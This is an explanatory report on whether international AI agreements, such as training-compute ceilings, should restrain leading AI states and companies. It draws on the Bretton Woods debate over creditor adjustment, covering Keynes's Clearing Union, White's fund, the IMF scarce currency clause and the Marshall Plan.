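# Should International AI Agreements Bind the Leading Developers as Well as Those Behind?

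## What would it mean for an AI agreement to bind its leaders?

An international AI agreement is a set of commitments among states about how they and the companies under their laws develop and use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from shared safety tests to a halt on building more capable systems. Much of the debate is about how strict the rules should be. A separate question is whether they should restrain the countries and companies that already have the most capable AI, those trying to catch up, or both.

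In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A leader is a state or company at or near the front in AI capability. A follower is one behind the leaders, whether it is trying to catch up or only uses AI that others have built. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

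An agreement legally binds every state that has ratified it, but in practice it restrains only those that would otherwise have done what it forbids. A landlocked country, for example, gives up very little by signing a ban on whaling.

### A ceiling on training compute

A common proposal for limiting AI is a worldwide ceiling on training compute, measured in FLOP per model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes such a ceiling as the standard case when asking how an agreement might end. The ceilings in treaty drafts vary, but round numbers are enough to show how the burden shifts.

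The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and capabilities, used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and later models may well have used more, so this figure is best read as a minimum. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As an example, we can measure compute in units of 10^26 FLOP and suppose that the leading company's largest run uses 5 units, a follower's largest run uses 1, and both companies' largest runs have been growing fivefold a year.

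Suppose the ceiling is set at 6 units, just above the leader. Nobody has to change anything on the day it takes effect. If both companies keep growing at the old pace, the leader reaches the ceiling in about six weeks and the follower in a little over thirteen months. But the leader may no longer need bigger runs. Finke points out that a compute limit would not pause AI development even if it were lower than what developers commonly use, because better training data and algorithms would go on improving the models. A leader that relies on those improvements loses nothing at 6 units, but the follower might lose a great deal. If the follower's methods are half as efficient, it needs 10 units to match what the leader gets from 5, so the ceiling restrains only the follower.

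A ceiling of 4 units, just below the leader's level, would force the leader to make its next run a fifth smaller than its last. The follower could still quadruple its own, which would take about ten months at the old pace. Until then, the ceiling would constrain only the leader. If it covers only new training runs, however, the leader keeps its 5-unit model, and nobody else may ever use as much compute to train one. If companies must also withdraw existing models above the limit, the leader loses that advantage too.

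All of these rules are symmetric, meaning that the wording is the same for every party, but other symmetric rules have different effects. If every company had to cut its largest training run by a fifth, the two companies would be at 4 units and 0.8, and the leader would still have five times as much compute. A rule that let each company double its training compute every year would preserve the same ratio, but the gap would grow from 4 units to 8 in the first year. Under a fixed ceiling of 4 units, by contrast, the follower could eventually match the leader's compute. The wording of a rule therefore reveals little about its burden, which also depends on where the parties are when the rule begins and where they were heading without it.

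### Who leads, and by how much

A party's position relative to the others also affects whether it signs. Finke argues that the signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one. The many estimates of that gap measure quite different things.

The United States is far ahead in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, these shares are based on customs records and include chips China makes itself. They show where chips ended up, not who owns them or trains models on them. The Chinese share is probably less reliable than the American one, since customs records are a poor guide to smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent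 of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's total compute.

Older estimates put China's share higher. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives shares of about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Epoch AI's American and Chinese figures for May 2025 were nearly the same, but they measured the performance of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips working together) in each country. The difference between 15% and 10% may come from the change of method, so it doesn't show that China's share fell.

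The gap in capability is much smaller, and is usually measured by how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

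If negotiators set a ceiling by reference to the leader's position, that position could be out of date before they finished the text. Estimates of the American lead fell in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot presented a new model, Kimi K3. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI executives and policymakers had taken comfort in a supposed lead of six to 12 months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged the same month that either the gap between China and the United States or the one between open and closed models had shrunk to something like three to five months. By October the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Less than three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable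 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters for a different group of followers, the states that train no models themselves. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while users reach a closed model only through its developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the full lag could be longer. For early 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight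 models* lists an average lag of four months in general capability, but six to seven months in cybersecurity. A state that trains nothing can therefore use a model several months behind the best publicly available closed ones, provided it has the chips to run it.

AI companies' resources differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, by Epoch AI's count. But owning chips does not make a company a leader. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI thinks it likely that most AI compute does not go to frontier developers. Amazon, one of the five owners, has an open-weight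 model that is half a year behind by Raschka's measure.

Whether a country counts as a leader or a follower depends on which countries it is compared with. The United States is a leader on all these measures. China is a follower compared with the United States but a leader compared with almost everyone else. Poleg, working from Epoch AI's database, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. An agreement to "bind the leaders" could therefore cover the United States alone or both countries, and what China stood to gain would depend on which. Taiwan would also have some weight in a negotiation, even without a frontier model of its own, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

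### Restraint, disclosure and transfer

A compute ceiling is an example of a duty of restraint, which requires a party to refrain from building, training or releasing something, or to do so more slowly. Agreements can contain two other kinds of obligation. A duty of disclosure requires a party to report what it is doing, submit to tests or admit inspectors. A developer might have to notify an international office before any training run above a certain size, and the EU's AI Act already includes reporting duties for some developers. A duty of transfer requires a party to give others money, computing power, technology or access to models. A treaty could oblige each leading state to reserve a twentieth of its AI computing capacity for researchers in states that have little.

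Each of these duties can be worded the same way for every company and still burden some more than others. In the example above, a duty to report every run of 1 unit or more covers both companies, while the same duty at 2 units covers only the leader. The paperwork takes little work in either case. The greater concern is that what an inspector might learn could leak, because the company with the best methods has the most to lose and its rivals have the most to gain.

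A duty of transfer looks like the clearest case of a burden on leaders, since only they have much to give. A clause that required "every party" to share its surplus computing power would in practice fall on them. But the transfer may also strengthen the giver. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness for states without frontier models. If these states adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can later restrict the service, hold back its best capabilities or dictate the terms of trade. If they don't, they risk falling behind economically and militarily. Free access to a leader's model might reduce the weakness but deepen the dependency, so a leader could find a duty to provide it quite easy to accept. A duty to transfer chips or know-how would be a greater burden, because the recipient could go on using them without the leader's permission.

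### States sign, companies build

Identifying the leader is a further complication. Treaties are agreements between states, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies how states make and leave them. But private companies train nearly all frontier models. The United States could accept a compute ceiling without having trained any large models itself, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and their investors would bear the cost.

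A duty on a leading company usually takes two steps. A state makes a promise to other states, then passes and enforces a domestic law that makes its companies comply. A government might sign and never legislate, or a company might respond to the law by moving its training to a country outside the agreement. Companies would also try to shape the rule itself. Finke expects those with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet any condition that would loosen the limit, regardless of the condition's purpose. The burden within a leading state can also be very uneven. A ceiling of 4 units restrains a company at 5 but leaves its domestic rival at 1 free to grow, so the rival may lobby for a treaty that the larger company opposes.

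### An older dispute about the same question

Diplomats faced a similar question about money at the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where the Allied countries settled the rules of the postwar monetary system. They debated whether those rules should constrain the countries in the strongest position as well as the weak ones. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, wanted them to. The comparison is useful because the parties stood in a similar relation. Any plan needed the consent of the United States, which was also the country that a rule for the strong would have restrained. It also helps that the drafts survive, along with eighty years of evidence about how the resulting system worked. How far the likeness extends is uncertain. One country's trade surplus is necessarily a deficit elsewhere, but it is much less clear that a lead in AI imposes anything comparable on those behind.

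## What did Keynes want creditor nations to do?

A debtor or deficit nation spends more abroad than it earns there, so it has to borrow or draw on its reserves, the gold and foreign currency it keeps for settling international debts. A creditor or surplus nation earns more abroad than it spends and builds up claims on other countries. Economists use "adjustment" to mean the changes in spending, prices, exchange rates or trade policy that bring a country's foreign payments back towards balance. Either the debtor or the creditor can adjust, but Keynes thought the old monetary system had left most of the adjustment to debtors.

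### Why debtors had to move first

Under the gold standard, each country fixed the value of its currency in gold and covered its deficits by shipping gold abroad. A debtor losing gold had to restrict credit until spending, prices and eventually wages fell, which reduced its imports and made its exports cheaper. In theory, the country receiving the gold would see credit become easier and prices rise, and its people would buy more from abroad.

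The same rule applied to both countries, but the creditor could avoid following it. Its central bank could take in the gold without loosening credit for as long as it liked, whereas the debtor would eventually run out of reserves. *Emerging Markets and the International Financial Architecture* (Kregel, 2015) describes creditor countries doing much the same, using counterinflationary policies to hold back credit and prices. It quotes Keynes's complaint that the system put the burden on the countries least able to support it, "making the poor poorer".

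The system had worked better in the nineteenth century, when London and Paris were the main creditor centres. Keynes (1942) recalled in *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* that gold reaching them promptly led to expansion and more lending abroad. That stopped after New York became the main creditor. Keynes wanted to prevent the creditor from remaining "entirely passive", because the debtor, already the weaker party, might otherwise face "an intolerably heavy task".

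Keynes argued from economics as well as fairness. When several debtors cut their imports at once, each cut reduces another country's exports, which makes the problem worse for all of them. If the creditor buys more instead, trade grows as the gap closes. But Keynes did not think the creditor was always at fault. He accepted that a country unable to produce enough to maintain its standard of living would have to lower it, and that a country whose wages and prices were out of line would have to change its exchange rate. The creditor's help mattered most to a debtor that could produce enough but could not find buyers.

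### Overdrafts without a fund

His remedy was the International Clearing Union, in effect a bank whose customers were central banks. *Keynes's Battle over International Monetary System* (Hirai, 2016) traces the plan through several drafts, from September 1941 to 28 August 1942. The Union would keep its accounts in a new unit called bancor, which it would define as a weight of gold. Each member's currency would have an agreed value in bancor. Companies and ordinary banks would keep using national currencies and would never handle bancor.

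In Hirai's example of the mechanism, one bancor is worth one dollar or two pounds, and a British company sells a car to an American company for one dollar. The seller takes the bill to the Bank of England and receives two pounds. The Bank of England passes the bill to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which collects a dollar from the buyer. The Union then adds one bancor to the Bank of England's account and subtracts one from the Federal Reserve's. Over a year, most such payments would cancel out, leaving each country with one net balance against all the others. Britain could therefore use a surplus with Europe to offset a deficit with the United States.

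A country in deficit could run a negative balance up to a limit called its quota. The 1942 text suggests basing quotas on all or part of the sum of each country's exports and imports in an average prewar year. A country with exports of 400 million and imports of 600 million could have a quota of up to 1,000 million.

Nobody had to pay anything in to fund these overdrafts. Keynes took the principle from ordinary banking. If credits can only move between accounts within the system, every credit has a matching debit and the bank can never run short. Members could pay in gold and receive bancor for it, but they could not exchange bancor for gold. A creditor could only transfer its balance to another member, as payment or as a loan.

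Keynes concluded that the overdrafts cost the creditor nothing, because they used purchasing power that it had chosen to leave idle and could spend whenever it liked. This description is rather generous, because the creditor has already shipped the goods and holds in return a claim that is useful only when other members have something it wants to buy. Gardner raised this difficulty in *The British Proposal for an "International Clearing Union"*, a Federal Reserve memo dated 1945 that must have been written in early 1943, since it treats the plan as confidential. Gardner expected that a world desperate for American goods after the war would hardly let the United States import more than it exported for many years. Its bancor would meanwhile earn no interest.

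The benefit to debtors was much clearer, and Britain expected to be a debtor. Kregel notes that automatic credit would have let Britain buy the imports it needed for reconstruction without first earning dollars or borrowing them from the United States.

### What a large balance would cost

To discourage large balances, Keynes proposed an annual charge on creditors and debtors alike. If B is a country's average balance over the year, positive or negative, and Q is its quota, then

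annual charge = 1% × max(0, |B| − Q/4) + 1% × max(0, |B| − Q/2)

where |B| is the size of the balance regardless of its sign. A country would pay nothing on a balance of up to a quarter of its quota, 1% on the part between a quarter and a half, and 2% on anything beyond that.

A creditor with a quota of 1,000 million bancor and an average balance of 600 million would pay 4.5 million a year, or 0.75% of its balance. It would owe 3.5 million because its balance exceeds a quarter of the quota by 350 million, and another 1 million because it exceeds half the quota by 100 million. A debtor with an overdraft of 600 million would owe the same amount.

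This is a weak incentive to adjust. If the creditor imported an extra 100 million of goods, its balance would fall to half its quota and it would save 2 million a year. A government that valued its surplus because exporters employed many voters, or because it wanted reserves for the next crisis, would have been unlikely to change its policy to save that much.

The creditor could also escape the charge without importing anything, by lending part of its balance to a debtor, which the text allowed. If it lent 350 million to a country with the same quota and an overdraft of 600 million, both would be at exactly a quarter of their quotas and neither would pay the charge. Even an interest-free loan would leave the creditor better off, provided the debtor repaid it. Keynes might have been content with this outcome, since the money would no longer be idle, but the debtor would still owe as much in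 total.

Creditors could also bear the same charge more easily than debtors. A creditor would pay it from money it had no immediate use for, while a debtor would have to earn more abroad or borrow more.

Keynes called the charges "not absolutely essential to the scheme". He valued them partly as a sign that the Union disapproved of excessive credits as much as excessive debts. Even so, Riddle (1943), in *British and American Plans for International Currency Stabilization*, found charging creditors "most unusual" and could hardly imagine the United States, or any other country that expected to be a creditor, agreeing to it.

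### Different duties at the same thresholds

The charge was the part of the plan that treated creditors and debtors most equally. The other rules also depended on the size of a country's balance relative to its quota, but they were much harder on debtors. A Governing Board would apply these rules, and its members would have votes in proportion to the quotas of the states that appointed them. The table lists the duties in the August 1942 text.

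| Balance compared with quota | Debtor | Creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | Needs the Board's permission to increase its overdraft by more than a quarter of its quota in a year | No limit on growth |
| Above a quarter | Pays 1% on the excess; after a year, may devalue its currency by up to 5% a year without permission | Pays 1% on the excess |
| Above half | Pays a further 1%; the Board may require a devaluation, controls on capital leaving the country and the surrender of gold or other reserves | Pays a further 1%; after a year, must discuss remedies with the Board but makes the final decision |
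| Above three quarters | After a year, the Board may ask for corrective measures; if the overdraft is still too large two years later, it may declare a default | No further duty |
| Equal to the quota | Has reached the maximum overdraft | No maximum |

Letting a debtor devalue, or lower the official value of its currency, was a concession, since it would make the country's exports cheaper. Almost everything else in the debtor's column was a restraint. A country in default could no longer draw on its account without permission, and other members would pay the Union what they owed that country, to reduce its overdraft. The quota strictly limited how much a debtor could owe, but for a creditor it was only a measure of how large its balance had grown.

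The creditor would have discussed with the Board measures that could each have reduced the imbalance, including expanding credit and demand at home, raising its wages or the value of its currency, reducing tariffs, and lending to poorer countries. But the text left "the ultimate decision in its own hands", so a creditor could listen to the advice and do nothing. It would then pay the small charge and go on accumulating bancor.

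A creditor could also leave the Union on a year's notice, but it could still use its balance only for transfers to other central banks. Keynes argued that joining required no greater surrender of sovereignty than a commercial treaty. Whyman (2014), in *Keynes and the International Clearing Union*, calls this claim a little disingenuous, because ordinary commercial contracts do not restrict what a seller can do with the proceeds. The restriction on using its balance probably burdened a creditor more than any of its formal duties in the table.

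Keynes also suggested a stronger sanction in the 1942 text. Trade treaties could generally ban import quotas and higher duties but let a country with a large overdraft at the Union impose them on imports from a country with a large credit. Losing export markets would have hurt a creditor far more than a charge of 1% or 2%. But Keynes left these exceptions to individual treaties instead of putting them in the Union's constitution, so a creditor could avoid them by refusing to sign any treaty that contained one.

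Keynes also mentioned a possible levy on surplus balances to help repay overdrafts that the Union granted for postwar relief. This would have amounted to a duty of transfer, but he described it as an example of what the Union might do, not a necessary part of the plan.

### The harsher early draft

Keynes originally meant to ask more of creditors. The Bank of England's history of the war years notes that his memorandum of 8 September 1941 emphasised their responsibility. Whyman summarises an early draft, probably from the same month, in which a creditor whose balance exceeded half its quota had to take corrective measures, such as letting its currency rise by up to 5% a year. Creditors also had to hand over 5% of any excess above a quarter of their quota and 10% of any excess above half. At the end of the year, the Union's reserve fund would take any excess above the full quota.

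The creditor with 600 million bancor would then have paid 22.5 million a year if the higher rate replaced the lower one, or 27.5 million if both applied, at least five times the 4.5 million due under the 1942 text. A creditor with 1,200 million would have lost 200 million outright. The draft also required debtors that owed more than half their quotas to devalue, and barred them from letting capital leave without permission. Compulsion began at the same threshold for creditors and debtors.

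By August 1942, Keynes had dropped the compulsion on creditors. In a letter to the economist Roy Harrod on 7 August, Keynes (1942) recalled the proposals for "confiscating excess surplus balances", which Harrod had much disliked. He considered requiring creditors to lend debtors any surplus above half their quotas, but thought this "very awkward to explain and justify" and a little too close to confiscation. He preferred to leave the draft alone, though he granted that special measures might become necessary if surpluses grew too large. According to Whyman, feedback from Keynes's peers led to the general move from fixed rules to discretion. Much of the softening therefore took place in Britain, before American officials had received a written version.

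Later drafts dropped the high rates on credit balances but kept a smaller charge, which was still there in August 1942 and in the version Britain published in April 1943, although Whyman writes that Keynes reluctantly dropped the charge. Other changes made the published version less favourable to debtors. According to Riddle, a debtor now had to wait two years instead of one before it could devalue without permission, and could do so only once. Gardner noted that the Board could cancel the charge on creditors and raise the one on debtors if it feared too much expansion in the world economy.

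### White's fund

Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury drew up a rival plan for an International Stabilization Fund. Its members would contribute gold, national currencies and government securities worth at least $5 billion in total. A country short of dollars could buy them from the Fund with its own currency. If Britain did so, the Fund would hold fewer dollars and more pounds.

This limited what a creditor had to provide. In Riddle's example, the United States has a quota of $2 billion. It would have to contribute that amount but could choose whether to lend more.

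The Clearing Union had no such limit. Riddle estimated that its quotas would total about $30 billion if every country except the wartime enemies joined, with an American share of about 14%. If all the other members used their full overdrafts and the United States was the only creditor, it would accumulate nearly $26 billion in bancor. Riddle did not expect this, but thought that debts might reach half that figure or more over a period of years. The charge on the full $26 billion would have been slightly less than half a billion dollars a year. That is small compared with the balance, which would represent $26 billion from American exports and other receipts that the country had not yet spent abroad.

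The plans also distributed votes differently. The Spectator (1943) remarked that Keynes and White had each given their own country the greatest voting power. Keynes's formula was based on trade and, by Riddle's estimate, gave Britain about 16% of the votes and the United States 14%. White's formula took account of gold and national income, and in April 1943 it would have given the United States 25%.

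White's plan made limited provision for creditors. If the Fund was running low on a currency, it would send the issuing country a report on the causes, with recommendations, and try to share out the remaining supply fairly. It could borrow more of the currency only with that country's approval. The plan also included a charge of at least 1% a year, but this applied to debtors whose currency the Fund held in excess of their quotas, not to creditors.

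Riddle concluded that neither plan could compel a creditor to change its policies. The plans differed more in how much credit the creditor might have to extend while it decided whether to change them.

### The scarce currency clause

The United States would not accept the Clearing Union, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created at Bretton Woods followed White's design. The IMF's Articles of Agreement did include one way to put pressure on creditors. Members normally needed the IMF's approval to restrict payments for current trade, but Article VII, the scarce currency clause, made an exception when a currency ran short. That currency was likely to be the dollar, since many countries would need American goods after the war and would have little to sell in return.

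The clause began with mild measures. If a currency was becoming generally scarce, the IMF could issue a report on the causes and recommend ways to end the scarcity. A representative of the country concerned would help write the report. The IMF could also ask to borrow the currency from that country, but the country could refuse. The IMF could require the country to sell its currency for gold, but only while the IMF had gold to offer.

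A formal declaration had stronger effects. The IMF had to declare a currency scarce if demand seriously threatened its ability to supply that currency, whether or not it had issued a report. It would then ration its supply, taking account of members' relative needs and the general economic situation. Any member could also temporarily limit exchange operations in that currency after consulting the IMF.

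Suppose a country's importers wanted $500 million a year, while its exports and its ration from the IMF provided only $300 million. The government could block up to $200 million of purchases by whatever method it chose, but had to relax the limits as soon as conditions allowed. The United States could ask for changes in how the limits worked, and the other government had to give such requests "sympathetic consideration". But members also promised not to use earlier agreements with one another to obstruct the clause, so the United States could not have used an old trade treaty to stop the restrictions.

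The restrictions would have reduced American exporters' sales, giving the US government a reason to import more, lend more or lower its tariffs. Keynes had suggested a similar sanction for individual trade treaties, but Article VII put it into the main agreement and made it available to every member at once. On paper, this part of the final agreement was tougher on creditors than the Clearing Union's rules of August 1942.

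Still, the clause did not oblige a creditor to adjust. The creditor could accept the loss of exports and keep its surplus. The trigger also depended on the IMF's supply of the creditor's currency, not on the size of the creditor's surplus. A country could run a very large surplus without causing a formal scarcity if the IMF sold little of its currency, or if other countries could get enough of it through loans and aid.

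In a memorandum of April 1943 that Hirai summarises, Keynes wrote that White's plan made no sense without some way of rationing scarce currencies, but that a practical one would be extremely hard to devise. According to Kregel, he doubted that anyone would ever invoke the scarce-currency clause. The clause is still in the IMF's amended Articles, but the IMF has never declared a currency scarce under it.

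## Why did creditor nations escape the duty to adjust?

American officials accepted that a creditor could be partly responsible for an imbalance. Before the Bretton Woods conference, the US Treasury explained what it expected the IMF to advise a country whose currency had become scarce. Edward Bernstein, the American delegation's chief technical adviser, recalled the advice in *Panel Session I* (Mussa, Bernstein and colleagues, 1993). If demand at home was too low, the country should expand credit and investment. If productivity had risen faster than wages, it should encourage wages to rise, and in extreme cases it might change its exchange rate. Keynes wanted the Clearing Union to discuss much the same measures with creditors. The Americans objected mainly to the credit they might have to provide in the meantime.

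### An open-ended commitment

In Riddle's worst case for the Clearing Union, the United States would have accumulated nearly $26 billion in bancor, about an eighth of what the American economy produced in 1943. The final IMF agreement set the American contribution at $2.75 billion, just over a tenth of that.

Quotas would have capped the United States' commitment under Keynes's plan, but the amount would have depended on how much other members borrowed and how little the United States bought from them. The Union would also have revised the quotas every year after a transition period. Congress would therefore have had to approve the commitment without knowing how large it might become.

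In September 1943, the British stopped insisting on what negotiators called the "unlimited liability" of creditors. Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, calls this the crucial breakthrough. He quotes the British economist Lionel Robbins, who described the rest as "a compromise between essentially friendly negotiators".

Any agreement needed the approval of a Congress that Ikenberry describes as "tight-fisted". White had designed his plan with that in mind, and according to a 2022 review in the IMF's magazine, he was probably right that Congress would never ratify an agreement based on a new international currency instead of the dollar. In the summer of 1945 the House approved the Bretton Woods agreements by 345 votes to 18 and the Senate by 61 to 16. Congress was willing to accept a limited contribution, but nobody asked it to vote on a larger one. American negotiators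 also had an interest in making Congress sound difficult, since it gave them a reason to refuse concessions.

Americans also worried that easy credit would reward careless debtors. Riddle pointed out that neither plan tested a country's finances before granting its first credits. Officials would struggle to refuse a government that had joined believing it had a line of credit, or to judge whether it was using that credit too quickly. Meanwhile, the government could put off correcting the causes of its deficit. Riddle thought this danger was greater under Keynes's plan because its overdrafts were much larger.

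Bernstein, in *Reflections on Bretton Woods*, agreed that $30 billion was too much to offer without conditions. He also doubted that Keynes really wanted that much, and quoted a letter in which Keynes hoped for an IMF board of "cautious bankers". But Americans were divided over White's plan. Some Federal Reserve officials thought it too lenient, while the economist Jacob Viner compared it to an umbrella when the world needed a bomb shelter.

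The worry about careless debtors was reasonable, but it was an argument for stricter conditions on borrowing, not for letting creditors keep their surpluses indefinitely.

### Power and ideas

Historians disagree about how much American power decided the outcome. Boughton (1998), in *Harry Dexter White and the International Monetary Fund*, wrote that White's plan prevailed because of American economic and political strength, not because White was the better thinker. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, gave ideas a larger part, arguing that White was more committed than Keynes to a system open to all countries and gave monetary discipline a higher priority.

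The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods* says White's advantage came only partly from the United States holding most of the world's gold and being the only creditor that mattered. Britain was also defending its empire's trade preferences, which gave the Americans the "high moral ground".

Other accounts put more weight on power. One published by PBS calls the outcome a "brutal deal" that Britain accepted because it needed American money. Ikenberry takes a middle position, arguing that American power set the broad limits of the settlement while a group of British and American economists, many influenced by Keynes, filled in the details. Their shared ideas help explain why the agreement left governments room to pursue full employment, which free traders in the State Department had not sought.

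Power seems the better explanation for the narrower question of creditors' duties. Ikenberry himself traces the disagreement over creditor and debtor obligations more to the two countries' domestic circumstances than to the economists' professional judgments. The US Treasury's own advice to creditors also supports this explanation, since it shows that American officials had already accepted much of the economic argument. Even Keynes's and White's ideas differed along national lines. According to Boughton, Keynes wanted an independent counterweight to American economic power, and White wanted an institution that would support it.

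### Why the IMF never declared the dollar scarce

The Americans saw the scarce currency clause as a minor concession because, as Bernstein recalled, they expected neither a postwar depression nor an American surplus large enough to cause difficulties for other countries. The British valued the clause because they feared a repeat of the 1930s, when a depressed America had bought little from abroad.

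A severe dollar shortage followed almost at once, but it had a different cause. The war had damaged Europe's export industries and left the continent in urgent need of American goods. *The Great Dollar Shortage Debate* (Dellas and Tavlas, 2025) reports that the rest of the world used about $6 billion of its gold and dollars in 1946 and 1947 to cover its deficit with the United States. *International Currency and Reserve Plans* (Triffin, 1956) puts foreign countries' combined gold and dollar deficit at nearly $11 billion in 1947 alone.

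*Temporary Assistance* (Otago Daily Times, August 1947) carried a Reuters report that the IMF might declare the dollar scarce. Britain had just begun letting foreigners exchange the pounds they earned for dollars, as an American loan required, and its reserves were draining away. The report suggested that a declaration could temporarily release Britain from this obligation and let it discriminate against American goods. It might also alarm Congress into speeding up Marshall Plan aid. The IMF made no declaration, but Britain suspended the exchange later that month anyway.

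Creditor nations escaped the duty partly because of how the clause was worded. The test was the IMF's own supply of a currency, so the IMF could avoid declaring the dollar scarce by selling few dollars. Its quotas totalled only $7.7 billion in mid-1947, much of it in currencies that few importers wanted, so it could not have covered the world's deficit for even a year. The IMF's 1947 annual report said that the fund's resources were not meant for reconstruction and that governments would have to provide more aid.

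In April 1948 the IMF's executive board went further. According to Hansard (1948), the record of British parliamentary debates, it said that countries receiving Marshall Plan aid should ask to buy dollars "only in exceptional or unforeseen cases" during the first year. The board wanted to keep enough money to help members after the recovery. A Treasury minister told Parliament that the British government did not agree with the policy, though he described it as provisional. A 1949 US government paper in the State Department's files described the IMF's contribution to easing the dollar shortage as "modest", with nearly half of its currency sales going to Britain. The board had a sensible reason for saving its dollars, but its policy meant that members could be desperately short of dollars while the IMF was not.

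Debtors also had little need for the clause because they already had much of the freedom it offered. As Bernstein explained in Mussa and colleagues, the IMF's rules let European members keep their wartime controls on foreign payments during the transition to peace. Dellas and Tavlas add that the Marshall Plan allowed countries to restrict imports from the United States while exporting to it. A formal declaration would have given debtors few new powers and would have embarrassed the government that was aiding them.

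The IMF's staff also did not think the clause suited the problem. They saw the dollar shortage as a shortage of the real resources needed for rebuilding, and expected it to end once European production recovered. Buying fewer American machines and raw materials could have delayed that recovery.

The clause might have failed even if the IMF had used it. A 1947 discussion of the rules in New Zealand pointed out that letting debtors restrict their imports does not compel a creditor to buy more. If Britain blocked some American imports, its accounts might balance, but British consumers and factories would have fewer goods. Both countries would trade less until American exporters persuaded their government to act. Only the debtors' permission to restrict imports was automatic, although *Surplus country adjustment* (Patalano, 2019) describes the clause as an automatic way to push surplus countries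 into correcting chronic imbalances.

### The Marshall Plan

The United States eventually took on much of the burden voluntarily. Between 1948 and 1952, the Marshall Plan gave Western European countries $13.3 billion in grants and loans, or about 3% of their national incomes by Dellas and Tavlas's figures. This is roughly half of Riddle's $26 billion, so the United States spent about as much as it might realistically have had to lend under Keynes's plan. It also gave most of the money away, whereas the Clearing Union would at least have credited it with bancor.

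Cost alone therefore cannot explain the refusal of 1943. By 1948 the alliance with the Soviet Union had broken down, and Western Europe's recovery had become an American security interest. The Marshall Plan also let the United States choose the recipients, attach conditions and decide each year whether to continue. An automatic overdraft would have given the United States much less influence over how Europeans used the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) notes that the programme strengthened the American political and economic role in Europe and increased American trade there.

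It is debatable whether the Marshall Plan counts as adjustment. Keynes included international loans among the remedies open to a creditor, so it counts by his standard. But aid initially pays for a surplus instead of reducing it, because the recipient can keep buying the creditor's goods. The plan helped correct the imbalance later by reviving European industry.

Debtors had to adjust as well. Britain devalued the pound by 30.5% against the dollar in September 1949, and most of Western Europe then devalued too. Private investors also sent large sums to Europe from the early 1950s. By 1953, according to Triffin, foreign countries had a surplus of nearly $1 billion in gold and dollars even before counting American aid. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the Marshall Plan.

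The Marshall Plan is good evidence that a creditor may accept a very large cost without a duty to do so, if its own interests are strong enough. It is much weaker evidence that the duty was unnecessary, because the aid began three years after the war, when debtors had already spent much of their reserves, and it might have been far smaller without the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

Other creditors did much less through the IMF. Members in surplus were expected to finance those in deficit by supplying their own currencies through the Fund, but Bernstein reported that countries drew almost entirely dollars and pounds between 1947 and 1960. Apart from the German mark, continental European currencies made up only 1.4% of the total, although these countries' reserves had grown considerably. This was partly because borrowers usually asked for dollars.

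### When the United States became the debtor

American gold reserves fell by $9 billion between 1957 and 1965, as European central banks exchanged dollars for gold. The United States still had a trade surplus, but American investors were sending more money abroad than the surplus brought in. By 1971 the country had lost more than half its gold, and that year it imported more goods than it exported for the first time since 1893. The American government then began to argue that surplus countries should adjust.

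On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold and imposed a 10% surcharge on imports. He wanted Japan, West Germany and others to raise the value of their currencies. In December they agreed. The yen rose by about 17% against the dollar and the mark by nearly 14%, and the United States removed the surcharge. This was the most successful of the later attempts to make creditors adjust, but it relied on a threat from a very large importer, and other deficit countries had no rule they could use to get the same result. The new exchange rates lasted little more than a year. By March 1973 the main currencies were floating, with their values set largely by markets.

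The United States then proposed a permanent rule in talks on monetary reform between 1972 and 1974. Each country would have a normal level of reserves, and if its reserves rose or fell too far from that level, other governments would presume that it had to adjust. A surplus country that did nothing could eventually face special charges on its exports or lose the right to exchange more of its foreign currency for other reserves. Like Keynes's plan, the proposal used the size of a country's accumulated balance to decide when it should act.

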